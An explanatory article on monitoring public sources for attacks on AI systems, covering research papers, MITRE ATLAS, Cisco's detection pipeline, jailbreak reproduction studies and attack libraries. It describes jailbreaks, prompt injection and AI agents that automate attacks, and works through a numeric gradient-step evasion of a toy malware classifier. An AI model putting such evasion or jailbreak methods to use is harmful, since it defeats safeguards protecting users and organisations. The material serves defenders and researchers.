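# Open-source intelligence on attacks against AI systems: research papers, attack code and underground markets

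## What the monitoring is for and how it works

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information that an analyst gathers from sources anyone can lawfully access and then assesses to answer a stated question. Security teams that protect AI systems use it to track attacks on those systems. They read research papers, examine attack code that researchers have published online, search incident databases and watch the forums where criminals advertise.

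Suppose a company filters its customers' e-mail attachments with a malware classifier, a model it trained on a large collection of harmful and harmless program files. The model scores each new file, and the filter blocks files that score too high. An engineer finds a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, which reports that classifiers of this type let through most of the harmful files that had been altered to evade them. The team can retrain the model, add a second check after it, or leave things as they are. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists reduced accuracy among the drawbacks of this defence. A mail filter could then quarantine harmless invoices or let ordinary malware through.

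### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence staffs describe this work as a cycle. Someone asks a question, and analysts collect, process and analyse material, then deliver a judgement. The reader's feedback leads to a better question. Textbooks divide the steps differently but keep them in nearly the same order.

The team sets the question first because it determines how much they can ignore. The preprint belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make a machine-learning system err, leak information or serve the attacker, and of defences against them. NIST counted more than 11,354 references on that subject on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, too many for a mail-filtering company's staff to read. An analyst knows what to look for if the question is "Could someone who can only send mail through our filter make this attack work in the next three months,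 and is anybody doing so?", whereas "Is this paper bad news?" is too vague to guide her search.

She then collects the paper, any code from its authors or from others, similar cases in incident databases, reports by security vendors, and whatever forum material the company can lawfully see. Next she processes this material into records she can compare, noting for each item the type of model, the access the attacker needed, the number of queries, whether code exists, and the date. While doing this, she may also find that four of the six news items about the attack rest on one press release. Analysts call it circular reporting when several reports look independent but come from a single original.

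The analysis step requires her to understand the paper. With a malware classifier, she needs to know whether the attack changed the program itself or only the numbers that the classifier computes from it. This matters more than the headline success rate, because a program may no longer run after its bytes are altered, whereas an image is still an image after its pixels change. NIST describes two papers on network-security classifiers that both report that attacks from continuous domains such as images do not carry over readily, because they produce examples that could not exist in practice. It also describes work by Pierazzi and colleagues on the gap between changing the numbers and changing the file. If the attack in the preprint changed only the numbers, it shows a weakness in the model but is not yet a working attack on a mail filter.

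At the delivery stage, the analyst gives the judgement to the person who controls the budget before she has to decide, along with the reasons for it and how confident the analyst is. Her feedback may be that senders never see the filter's scores, only whether a message bounces. If the analyst didn't know that, the judgement changes and the cycle starts again.

The result is cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is assessed knowledge of attackers, their methods and their tools, used to choose defences. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, include in CTI both vulnerabilities and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file hash or a network address that suggest a system or file is malicious. They argue that AI systems also need new indicators, such as suspicious model weights or modified training scripts.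 For example, a list of known bad hashes does little to protect the mail company against evasion, because every altered file has a new hash.

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is one source of cyber threat intelligence (CTI). Another is telemetry, the usage and security records that only a system's operator can see. The company may be able to answer more questions from its own filter's logs than from any paper.

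### The main attacks, and what the attacker has to know

The preprint describes *evasion*, in which the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Szegedy and colleagues gave the problem a standard form in 2013. Given an input $x$, a classifier $f$ and a target label $t$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ with the smallest length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ such that $f(x+\delta)=t$. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

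*Poisoning* happens earlier in a model's life. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model so that it later behaves as he wants. NIST traces the earliest poisoning attacks in the literature to security products, starting with worm signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a certain pattern, then adds that pattern to his own files.

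In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times, often as a step towards another goal. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from CyberDefenders, a training site for security analysts, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, staff who play the attacker, queried an internal model until they could build a working copy. They searched the copy for inputs that it mishandled, then used those inputs to get the production model to approve requests for cloud resources that it should have refused.

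The other two attacks concern language models. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to do what its provider has forbidden. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model then follows them. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, whereas in prompt injection the user is often the victim of a stranger who wrote the material. Many writers do not distinguish between the terms. Krawczyk and colleagues define prompt injection broadly enough to cover malicious instructions in the prompt itself, and one of the datasets they list, a "prompt injections benchmark" of 5,000 samples, labels its hostile 40% as jailbreaks. An analyst who counts mentions of either term has to check what each author meant by it.

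The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says white-box research serves mainly to test systems against the worst case. A model that returns confidence scores gives an attacker more information than one that returns only a label, though NIST reports that recent black-box methods can succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

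If the preprint's attack turns out to be white-box, the mail company still has some reason for concern. An attacker can train a substitute model, make a white-box attack on it, and send the resulting files to the real target. Such attacks often transfer to the target, which researchers attribute partly to different models learning overlapping decision boundaries. The analyst would want to know whether the preprint reports testing this.

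### Attacks on AI, and attacks that use AI

A search for "AI attack" returns material on two kinds of attack. In one, the AI system is the target, as with the mail filter. In the other, a criminal uses AI to attack somebody else. Krawczyk and colleagues mention automated malware production, targeted phishing messages and deepfakes as examples of this second kind. Defences against the two kinds have little in common, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

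Investigators' reports on criminals' use of AI show how different that subject is from attacks on AI systems. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted a year of cases they had investigated at the AI company Anthropic into ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods intruders use against computer systems. Anthropic reports that attackers shifted from using AI for phishing towards using it inside systems they had already entered, for example to find valid accounts. That shift matters a great deal to a company worried about intruders, but it has no bearing on whether altered files get past a malware classifier.

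Most "AI" material on underground forums, where people discuss or sell criminal goods and methods, belongs to the second kind because of what the customers need. Someone who lives by fraud or break-ins can use a tool that writes convincing messages or code every day, against any victim, but needs an attack on an AI system only when one is keeping him from the money. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool identity checks for several state agencies, using masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures, to claim unemployment benefits. People who trade tips for such fraud may well talk about getting past the selfie check without mentioning AI, so a keyword search for AI would miss them.

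Some cases belong to both kinds. A deepfake presented to a face check is AI used against AI. A criminal who jailbreaks a commercial model to write phishing messages attacks the model first and the recipients afterwards. Analysts can ask which system has to fail for each step to succeed, and record the steps separately. They will need some such rule because the catalogues now mix the two kinds as well. *Updates* (2026) from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, announces both "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in the October release.

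### Four questions

Once the analyst has set aside the material about criminals' tools, she still has four different things to find out:

- Is the attack possible?
- Is it available to attackers?
- Is anyone using it?
- Is our system exposed to it?

People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next. The preprint, if it is sound, answers the first question for the models its authors tested. Working public code would largely answer the second, because an attacker would no longer need the skill to rebuild the method from the text. Neither the preprint nor the code is evidence that anyone has used the method. The analyst needs an incident for that, and even a well-documented incident at another company doesn't show whether her own filter is vulnerable. She can answer the fourth question only by testing the filter and reading its logs, which are not open sources.

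The answers to the first and third questions can differ widely. NIST summarises a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A team relying only on papers would have prepared for more sophisticated attackers than it faced. However, the sample would not have included pages that fooled the detector completely, and the cleverest attacks, if there were any, would be among those pages.

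Criminals can use an attack for months before a researcher writes it up, so a lack of papers does not show that the attack is impossible or unused.

### Attackers read the same papers

Attackers can also read everything the analyst collects. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems, lists this reading as part of an attack. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, with attackers' goals as columns and the techniques for reaching each goal beneath them. According to CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release of ATLAS has about 101 techniques under 16 goals.

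Three of the techniques concern research. In the first, *Search Open Technical Databases* (MITRE's AML.T0000), attackers search papers, preprints and technical blogs to learn how and where a particular victim uses AI, for instance by looking for publications by the victim's employees. Companies often train an open-source model architecture further on their own data. If the mail company's engineers named the architecture behind their filter in a blog post, an attacker can build a more faithful substitute, which makes the transfer attack described above more likely to work. The company therefore benefits from finding such a post before an attacker does.

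The second technique, AML.T0016.000, covers ready-made attack code. Researchers publish code so that others can reproduce their results. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* warns that attackers can turn research libraries into weapons, and it names three such libraries. The third technique, AML.T0017.000, covers attacks that attackers develop themselves. According to MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attacks*, they may start from existing libraries, implement ideas from public papers, or build an attack specifically for the victim's model.

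These three entries describe what attackers *may* do. They don't say how many attackers have done it or how long a paper takes to become a tool. There is firmer evidence, from ordinary intrusions, that attackers read what defenders publish about them. MITRE's *Search Threat Vendor Data* (2025), an ATT&CK entry, records that the group UNC3886 replaced indicators named in published reports, sometimes less than a week after publication. Another group, Contagious Interview, registered accounts with threat-intelligence services to look up reports on its own infrastructure. MITRE advises designing defences that do not depend on single indicators. This seems sensible for AI systems too. If a vendor publishes the exact pattern by which it recognises the altered files, the mail company should not count on that pattern for long.

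### How far to trust a report

Two grading schemes help the analyst keep the four questions apart. The first is from MITRE ATLAS, which in September 2025 began to give each technique a maturity label for the level of evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. *Realized* means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A label can therefore change quickly, so an analyst who quotes one should also give the release.

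*Feasible* and *Demonstrated* concern whether an attack is possible, and *Realized* concerns whether anyone has used it. No label covers availability, and none could cover how exposed a particular company is. The labels also don't measure frequency, since MITRE's definition of *Realized* requires only one incident.

MITRE itself has gone further and used the maturity labels as a guide to how likely attacks are. In February 2026 its ATLAS team investigated OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's systems without continuous supervision, and MITRE (2026) wrote that the work helped to "gauge attack maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood". It marked the theft of data through an agent's tools as *Realized* and escape from the agent's container to the host machine as *Demonstrated*. But security researchers produced all four cases in the investigation, so the cases show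 convincingly what an attacker could do to OpenClaw, but not how often attackers were doing it. A low label also offers little reassurance, because ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out. A technique that criminals use quietly may therefore be labelled *Feasible* or be missing from the catalogue.

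The second scheme, the Admiralty code, is much older and was not developed for AI. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The name comes from British naval intelligence, and NATO forces still use their own version.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
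| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the claim fits with everything else the analyst knows. She should set them separately, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. F and 6 mean that she has no basis for a grade, rather than that the source or claim belongs at the bottom of the scale. This is usually the case with a forum seller whose account is only a week old.

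The mail company has to grade each claim rather than the whole paper. If the preprint comes from a university group whose earlier results have held up, the source earns a B. The claim that the altered files got past the tested classifiers might get a 2, since the method resembles others that work. A remark in the last paragraph that criminals will soon adopt the attack comes from the same B source but gets a 6, because the authors offer no evidence for it. The first claim rises to a 1 if a second group independently repeats the experiment, but stays at 2 if a vendor's blog, two newsletters and a forum thread merely restate the preprint.

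## Research papers as early warning

The mail company's engineer found the preprint by chance. To catch the next one in time, the company needs a routine for finding papers, discarding most and testing the few that could apply to its filter. One analyst can run a small version. Cisco, the network-equipment company, runs a large automated one and has published its design.

### Finding papers and discarding most of them

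Researchers usually post a new attack as a preprint first. A conference version may follow months later, after peer review and sometimes with different results, so the analyst reads it even if she has the preprint. She also follows the AI laboratories' releases. A new model usually comes with a document about its safety tests. It also makes her old records less reliable, since an attack that worked on the previous model may fail on the new one.

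Search terms work best in pairs, one for the attack and one for the target. Searching for "adversarial example" alone returns many papers about images, while "evasion" together with "malware classifier" returns papers closer to the threats a mail filter faces. Because authors use these terms loosely, an analyst also tries related terms and looks through later papers that cite an attack she already knows.

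Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *AutoAdvExBench* how many papers such a search has to discard. They were collecting defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, but an analyst looking for attacks would filter papers in much the same way. They started with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted on arXiv in ten years. A simple statistical classifier cut these to just over 10,000, and a language model given a few examples cut them to 1,652. At that stage they accepted many false alarms to avoid missing a real defence. Removing papers without public code and close variants of the same idea left 211, and they kept 46 of those after trying to run the code.

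The analyst can follow the same order, starting with the quickest check. She can judge most papers by their titles and abstracts. For the rest, she reads the assumptions about the attacker and how success was measured, and she tries to reproduce the results of only a handful.

### What to record, and when to act

She fills in the same fields for every paper that survives. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024), in *Sandwich attack*, describe a jailbreak that mixes several languages in one prompt. A record of their paper might look like this:

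| Field | Entry | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Six chat models, among them GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus | Any other model needs its own test |
| Access needed | Black-box | Any customer could try it |
| Number of queries | One prompt per harmful question, after some preliminary tests | A cap on queries would hardly slow it down |
| Cost | Low, according to the authors | Money keeps nobody out |
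| Success measure | Ratings by the attacked models themselves and by GPT-4 | Someone should read a sample of the answers |
| Code released | The paper prints the template | An attacker needs no code |
| Defences tried | The providers' own safeguards | A separate filter needs its own test |

After reading the record of a paper, a reviewer can file the paper, have someone test the attack, or request an immediate change to the filter. Most papers are filed. A test is worthwhile when outsiders actually have the access that the paper assumes. An engineer then runs the attack against a copy of the filter on a machine isolated from the company's network, because code from a stranger may itself be malicious. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that papers and code repositories can also contain hidden instructions aimed at the AI agents that read them.

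If the attack works on the copy, the company has to choose a defence and accept its drawbacks, such as a few quarantined invoices. Defending before testing makes sense only if the defence has few drawbacks and is easy to remove.

### Cisco's pipeline

In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Cisco turns news of attacks on language models into protection for customers. Cisco sells the result as AI Defense, which screens the inputs and outputs of customers' models, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that the system works. The authors write that customer use has validated the system, but they give no detection rates or response times.

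The team starts by listing the models and attack techniques it wants to know about. It gives each a priority score and reviews the list regularly. Prompt injection through third-party material scores high because attackers use it often and can do a lot of damage with it. Some entries expire after 30, 60 or 90 days.

Every night the system collects the previous day's material. It takes preprints from the arXiv sections on artificial intelligence, on cryptography and security, and on computation and language, along with security blogs, vulnerability databases and vendors' reports. (A company that protects a malware classifier would want the machine-learning section as well.) Analysts can add items by hand. The system removes duplicates and then gives each item a score:

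$$P=\frac{T+0.5\,M+S+0.5\,E}{3}$$

Here $T$ is the average priority of the techniques, $M$ that of the affected models, $S$ the credibility of the source and $E$ the ease of implementation. The weights add up to 3, so $P$ is a weighted average and ranges from 0 to 5. The system sends items above a threshold to an analyst and archives the others.

The formula can give the same finding different scores depending on its source. If a preprint describes a top-priority technique that is easy to carry out against top-priority models, $T$, $M$ and $E$ are all 5. Cisco rates arXiv low for credibility because nobody has reviewed the papers. With an $S$ of 1, the item scores 3.7, while the same finding from a source rated 5 would score 5. Swanda and colleagues call the technique the primary factor, yet the formula gives credibility the same weight. It also combines the record of the source and the content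 of the claim into one number, whereas the Admiralty code rates them separately. $E$ depends partly on whether Cisco can write a detection rule for the attack and whether training data exist. That is sensible for planning a team's work, but a higher score does not always indicate a more dangerous attack.

When an analyst takes up an item, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, its reported success rates, the skills and resources it needs, and possible ways to detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the paper, asks whether existing rules cover the attack, and looks for legitimate uses that a new rule might block.

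Cisco then has two ways to protect customers, one faster than the other. The faster way is to write a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text. Cisco writes its signatures in YARA, a tool first made for recognising malware. Signatures suit attacks that reuse a fixed template. Before release, the team runs each new signature over its whole store of prompts to see what else it would catch, tries it in a staging environment, and then introduces it to customers gradually. The slower way is to retrain a detection model. The team uses the new technique to generate attack examples as training data, then runs the new model in "shadow mode", beside the live one but without blocking anything. Releasing a model this way takes several days to weeks. Records from customers' systems, where customers allow it, later show what the rules caught and missed.

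Cisco illustrates its speed with the Sandwich attack. Its post says that the paper appeared on 9 April, that the technique was in Cisco's pipeline by 12 April, and that its testers used it successfully on a customer's models on 26 April. The post omits the year, but it was 2024, since Robust Intelligence, which Cisco later acquired, covered the attack in its *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* on 29 May that year.

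Three days is quick, but this was an easy case because the attack was text-based and came with a printed template. The dates are also the vendor's own. The test on 26 April shows that one customer's models were exposed 17 days after publication. It isn't evidence of what attackers were doing, because Cisco's side ran the test.

Cisco has also published summaries of what it collects. The January 2025 roundup describes several jailbreak papers, with their success rates and the matching ATLAS techniques, but does not mention any retests. The February 2025 roundup includes Cisco's own research alongside outside papers. Such roundups are useful for finding papers, but an analyst who counts one as a second source for a paper's claim is mistaking circular reporting for confirmation.

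More recently the team has turned towards AI agents. In *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Chang (2026) still shows the same pipeline, condensed to four steps, but spends much of the presentation on scanners for agents' tools and add-ons, and on a filter under development that examines how agents use their tools. Announcing its *State of AI Security 2026* report, Cisco wrote that exploits conceived in research laboratories "have materialized", and cited reports from the second half of 2025 of both compromised AI systems and "AI-enabled malicious campaigns". Only the reports of compromised AI systems could show that attacks on AI now happen outside the laboratory, and Cisco does not say in the announcement how many of these there were.

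### What a paper proves

A sound attack paper shows that the attack works under its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The result holds for the models tested, as they were at the time. Upadhayay and Behzadan note that earlier multilingual jailbreaks had stopped working because providers had patched them. Anyone who relied on those older papers in April 2024 would have prepared for attacks that no longer worked.

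Results also carry over poorly from one model to another. Fang and colleagues turned 30 jailbreaks from published papers into code and ran them all against the same ten models, using the same questions and automated judge. One jailbreak succeeded every time on one model and never on another. Six of the attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but the most effective one worked 94% of the time. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b, the most robust model on average, succeeded only 9% of the time overall, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A company that deployed the model and looked only at the average would have missed that weakness.

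An experiment of this kind also does not show that the attack would get past the other checks around a real product, let alone that a criminal has used it.

### Why published success rates mislead

Success rates depend heavily on what the authors count as success. Many papers allow several attempts per question and count the question as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the reported rate after $K$ attempts is

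$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 30% of the time scores 76% if any success in four attempts counts. Deng and colleagues used a similar method, according to a summary by Upadhayay and Behzadan. They tried each request in several languages and recorded a success if any language produced unsafe content, which gave 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker can achieve, but a security team that limits repeated attempts would see lower numbers.

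Image generators add another difficulty, because an attack can get past the safety filter by producing pictures that are harmless or meaningless. In *PixJail*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish a picture that gets past the filter from one that also shows what the attacker asked for.

The figures for a jailbreak called SATA show how much such choices can change a result. Cisco's January 2025 roundup repeated the paper's success rates of 85% and 76% for its two versions. According to Fang and colleagues, the same paper reported 68% and 48% for GPT-4o, so the headline figures probably include models that were easier to fool. When Fang and colleagues reproduced the attack on GPT-4o, they got 88% and 64%, and they attributed the improvement on the first version partly to more reliable retries. An analyst who records only "SATA, 85%" leaves out the version, the models tested and how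 retries were handled.

Reproduction should settle such doubts, but the results can differ widely from the published ones. Across the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, the typical gap was 5.7 percentage points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. The average difference was only 0.26 points because overshoots and undershoots largely cancelled out. The procedure also favored higher rates. When a reproduction fell more than ten points short, a second AI agent looked for the cause and repaired the code, but nobody re-examined reproductions that scored too high.

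Sheng and colleagues reproduced eleven attacks on image generators with an average error of 2.1%. Their system rebuilds the code whenever the result is too far from the published number, and keeps the new version if it comes at least as close as the old one. A match produced this way shows that the published result is attainable, but it is weaker evidence that an independent group would have reached it without knowing the target number. Both teams also followed each paper's own definition of success as far as they could, so where that definition was lenient, the reproduction was judged leniently too.

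The code published with a paper often does not run. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code and could not get most of it working after a few hours on each, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They stress that this does not make the papers wrong. Even when attack code runs, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which benchmarked implementations of adversarial attacks, cautions against relying on off-the-shelf versions without validating them, because a poorly implemented attack makes the model look stronger than it is. Published attack success rates can therefore be too low as well as too high. *Claudini* (2026), which describes AI agents that search for better attacks, reports that even simple tuning of the settings can substantially improve existing attacks.

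Papers that propose defences have the worst record. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later researchers found to be ineffective. The usual mistake is to rely on standard white-box attacks to test the defence. These attacks follow the gradient, which measures how each small change to the input will move the model's output. Some defences add a processing step that makes the gradient useless, so the standard attack fails and the authors report a robust model, although the inputs that fool it still exist. An attacker can find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation. For the mail company, a paper that announces a fix for the attack in its preprint deserves at least as much suspicion as the preprint. The company can start by checking whether the authors attacked their own defence with a method designed to defeat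 it.

### How fast a paper becomes working code

Carlini and colleagues sifted all those papers to build AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether language models can break published defences without human help. The model receives the defence's code, a working version of the defended image classifier, 1,000 images, a limit on how far it may alter each image and, optionally, the paper describing the defence. It has to write a program that returns altered versions of the images. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals, so nobody has to judge the result.

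One part of the benchmark contains 51 implementations taken from real research code, often messy and badly documented. The other contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to make them as simple as possible to analyse. In the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues added a newer model and a combination of several agents.

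| Attacker | Simplified code | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The preprint is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code: its text counts 6 of the 51 implementations and a caption counts 9.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 performed almost equally on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. A team that judged the danger from the simplified code alone would have missed the change. The preprint also shows where attempts failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and completed the full attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software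 library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

These figures are old. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest model in the conference abstract is Claude Opus 4, and nobody appears to have published scores for models released in 2026. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that agents' scores on a test of repairing real software had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. The 37% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what attackers can do today.

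More recent evidence on jailbreaks shows much shorter times. In the system built by Fang and colleagues, one AI agent reads the paper and writes a specification, a second writes the code and a third checks it line by line. The system took an average of 28 minutes per attack, and 82% of the runs finished within an hour. Engineers adding attacks to test suites by hand had taken weeks or months. The two projects measured different tasks, though. Fang and colleagues rebuilt known attacks that work through text and left out those that require full access to the model, whereas AutoAdvExBench requires a white-box attack fitted to an unfamiliar defence.

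An analyst can therefore treat a prompt-template jailbreak as available on the day the paper appears. Cisco's three days would then be a period in which customers were exposed, even if that was fast by 2024 standards. The attack in the mail company's preprint is closer to the harder task, and it also requires the altered program to still run, which neither project tested. The company probably has longer to prepare, but it can't estimate how much longer from 2025 scores. This changes once somebody adds the method to a public attack library.

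### Whether to publish the details

If a paper can become a tool within an hour, what researchers put in it matters a good deal. Upadhayay and Behzadan printed their method in full. They acknowledged that it took few resources and was easy to use, but argued that the details would help other researchers and model developers find and fix the causes of such failures. *Claudini* argues more bluntly that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that silence helps only the attackers "who would find them anyway".

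There are good reasons to publish attacks in detail. The AI agents described in *Claudini* produced white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, so an attacker with similar agents may not need to wait for the next paper. Defenders also need the details. Cisco could not have written a signature for the Sandwich attack if it had known only that a multilingual jailbreak existed. And the thirty-odd broken defences would still look sound if researchers had not published their findings.

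The best reply to the claim that attackers would find these attacks anyway is that publication lets more people use them sooner. A few skilled people may rediscover an attack within months, while thousands can copy a published template the same day. Fang and colleagues concede that their own system may lower the barrier to misuse because it makes known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. In ordinary software security, researchers give the vendor time to issue a patch before they publish the details. Cisco points out that conventional patching does not work for attacks that exploit how language models process language. A provider can train a model against one template and still be vulnerable to a variant, so delaying publication may never make it safe.

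Many researchers compromise by publishing the paper and withholding the code. Fang and colleagues offer some evidence on how much protection this gives. They rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 67% without the code and 86% with it. They had picked the five partly for their large gains, so the usual difference may be smaller. The code added 5 percentage points for a simple template attack and 49 for a complicated one that runs over several turns.

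Withholding code can thus slow the imitation of complicated attacks, but it does little to prevent people from copying a jailbreak that consists of a paragraph of text. In that case, the template is worth withholding. Researchers can send it to the affected providers and to companies that write detection rules, and publish the success rates, the threat model and an explanation of why the attack works. Withholding the template would have delayed Cisco's signature only if nobody had sent Cisco the template. Small companies that aren't sent such templates would lose more, since they often have only public information to rely on.

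## Attack libraries and public code

The code behind a research paper usually fits one model and one dataset, and someone else may need days to make it run. Attack libraries remove most of that work by packaging known attacks as public software that people can run with little code. Users can run these attacks on any model they have put in a standard wrapper, and can switch from one attack to another by changing the attack's name in their code.

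Public attack tools let people with less training carry out attacks. In March 2023, MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in built with Microsoft. It connects Counterfit, Microsoft's tool for attacking models, to CALDERA, MITRE's platform for imitating an intruder in a company network, and follows the techniques in ATLAS. Security staff can use it to rehearse attacks on AI systems "without having a deep background in ML". Counterfit is public, so an attacker without that background can use it too, and ATLAS lists obtaining such ready-made code as a technique (AML.T0016.000). Arsenal launched with only a few attacker profiles, based on public information, and made documented attacks easier to repeat without adding new ones.

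### One gradient step, with numbers

Most libraries include the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2014. It changes an input in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the input written as a list of numbers, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

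A toy malware classifier uses three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: how random the bytes in the program's main section look ($x_1$), how much readable text the file contains ($x_2$), and how many suspicious system functions it calls ($x_3$). The classifier computes $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ and turns it into a probability that the file is harmful, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It blocks any file with $p \geq 0.5$.

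A harmful file has the features (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Then $z = 1.2 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$ and $p = 0.73$, so the filter blocks it. With the usual loss, $L = -\ln p$, the gradient is $(p-1)$ times the weights, or about (−0.54, 0.81, −0.27), and its signs are (−, +, −). With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the attacker changes the features to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Then $z = 0.8 - 1.2 + 0.2 = -0.2$ and $p = 0.45$, so the filter lets the file through.

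The step moved $z$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. Real models have far more inputs, so a much smaller change to each input is enough. With 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 moves $z$ by 1.

So far the attacker has changed only the feature values, and he still needs a program that has those features and does its job. Adding text is easy, but he may need the suspicious functions for the program to be useful to him. If he can raise only the text feature, and by the same 0.2, $p$ falls to 0.60 and the filter still blocks the file. Adding enough text to raise that feature by 0.34 brings $p$ below 0.5. A change that large would be obvious in a picture, but it is unlikely to be noticed here because hardly anyone looks at the bytes of an attachment.

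### What the library leaves to the attacker

The example program on the *Foolbox* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows how little code an attack takes. It wraps a model, picks an attack that repeats the gradient step many times, and tries eight values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. The library returns the altered images and a record of which ones fooled the model. But the user has to supply the model, which the example leaves as `model = ...`, and the images with their correct labels.

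| Part of the attack | What the library supplies | What the attacker must still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A wrapper for common machine-learning software | The model itself, a good substitute, or a way to query it |
| Direction of change | The gradient, or a search that uses only the model's answers | Enough queries, if he has no gradient |
| Input | Limits that keep each number in its range | A file he wants to send, and knowledge of which bytes he can change |
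| Check | A test of whether the wrapped model is fooled | Confirmation that the altered program still runs |
| Delivery | Nothing | A way to reach the victim past all the other checks |

A new library module therefore matters less to the mail company if its filter's weights are secret and senders see only whether a message bounces, and more if the filter uses a published model without retraining it.

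### The main libraries

CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are libraries for attacking classifiers. CleverHans comes from the CleverHans Lab, which Nicolas Papernot leads at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, according to the lab's *Our mission*. The library provides standard attacks for measuring how vulnerable a model is to altered inputs. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge wrote Foolbox for the same purpose, with an emphasis on speed. It includes decision-based attacks, which need only the model's final answer.

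The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a broader library, which IBM started and gave to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. Its PyPI page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, lists tools for evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference (learning about the training data from the model). The library also contains defences. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes it as intended for researchers comparing attacks and developers building secure applications.

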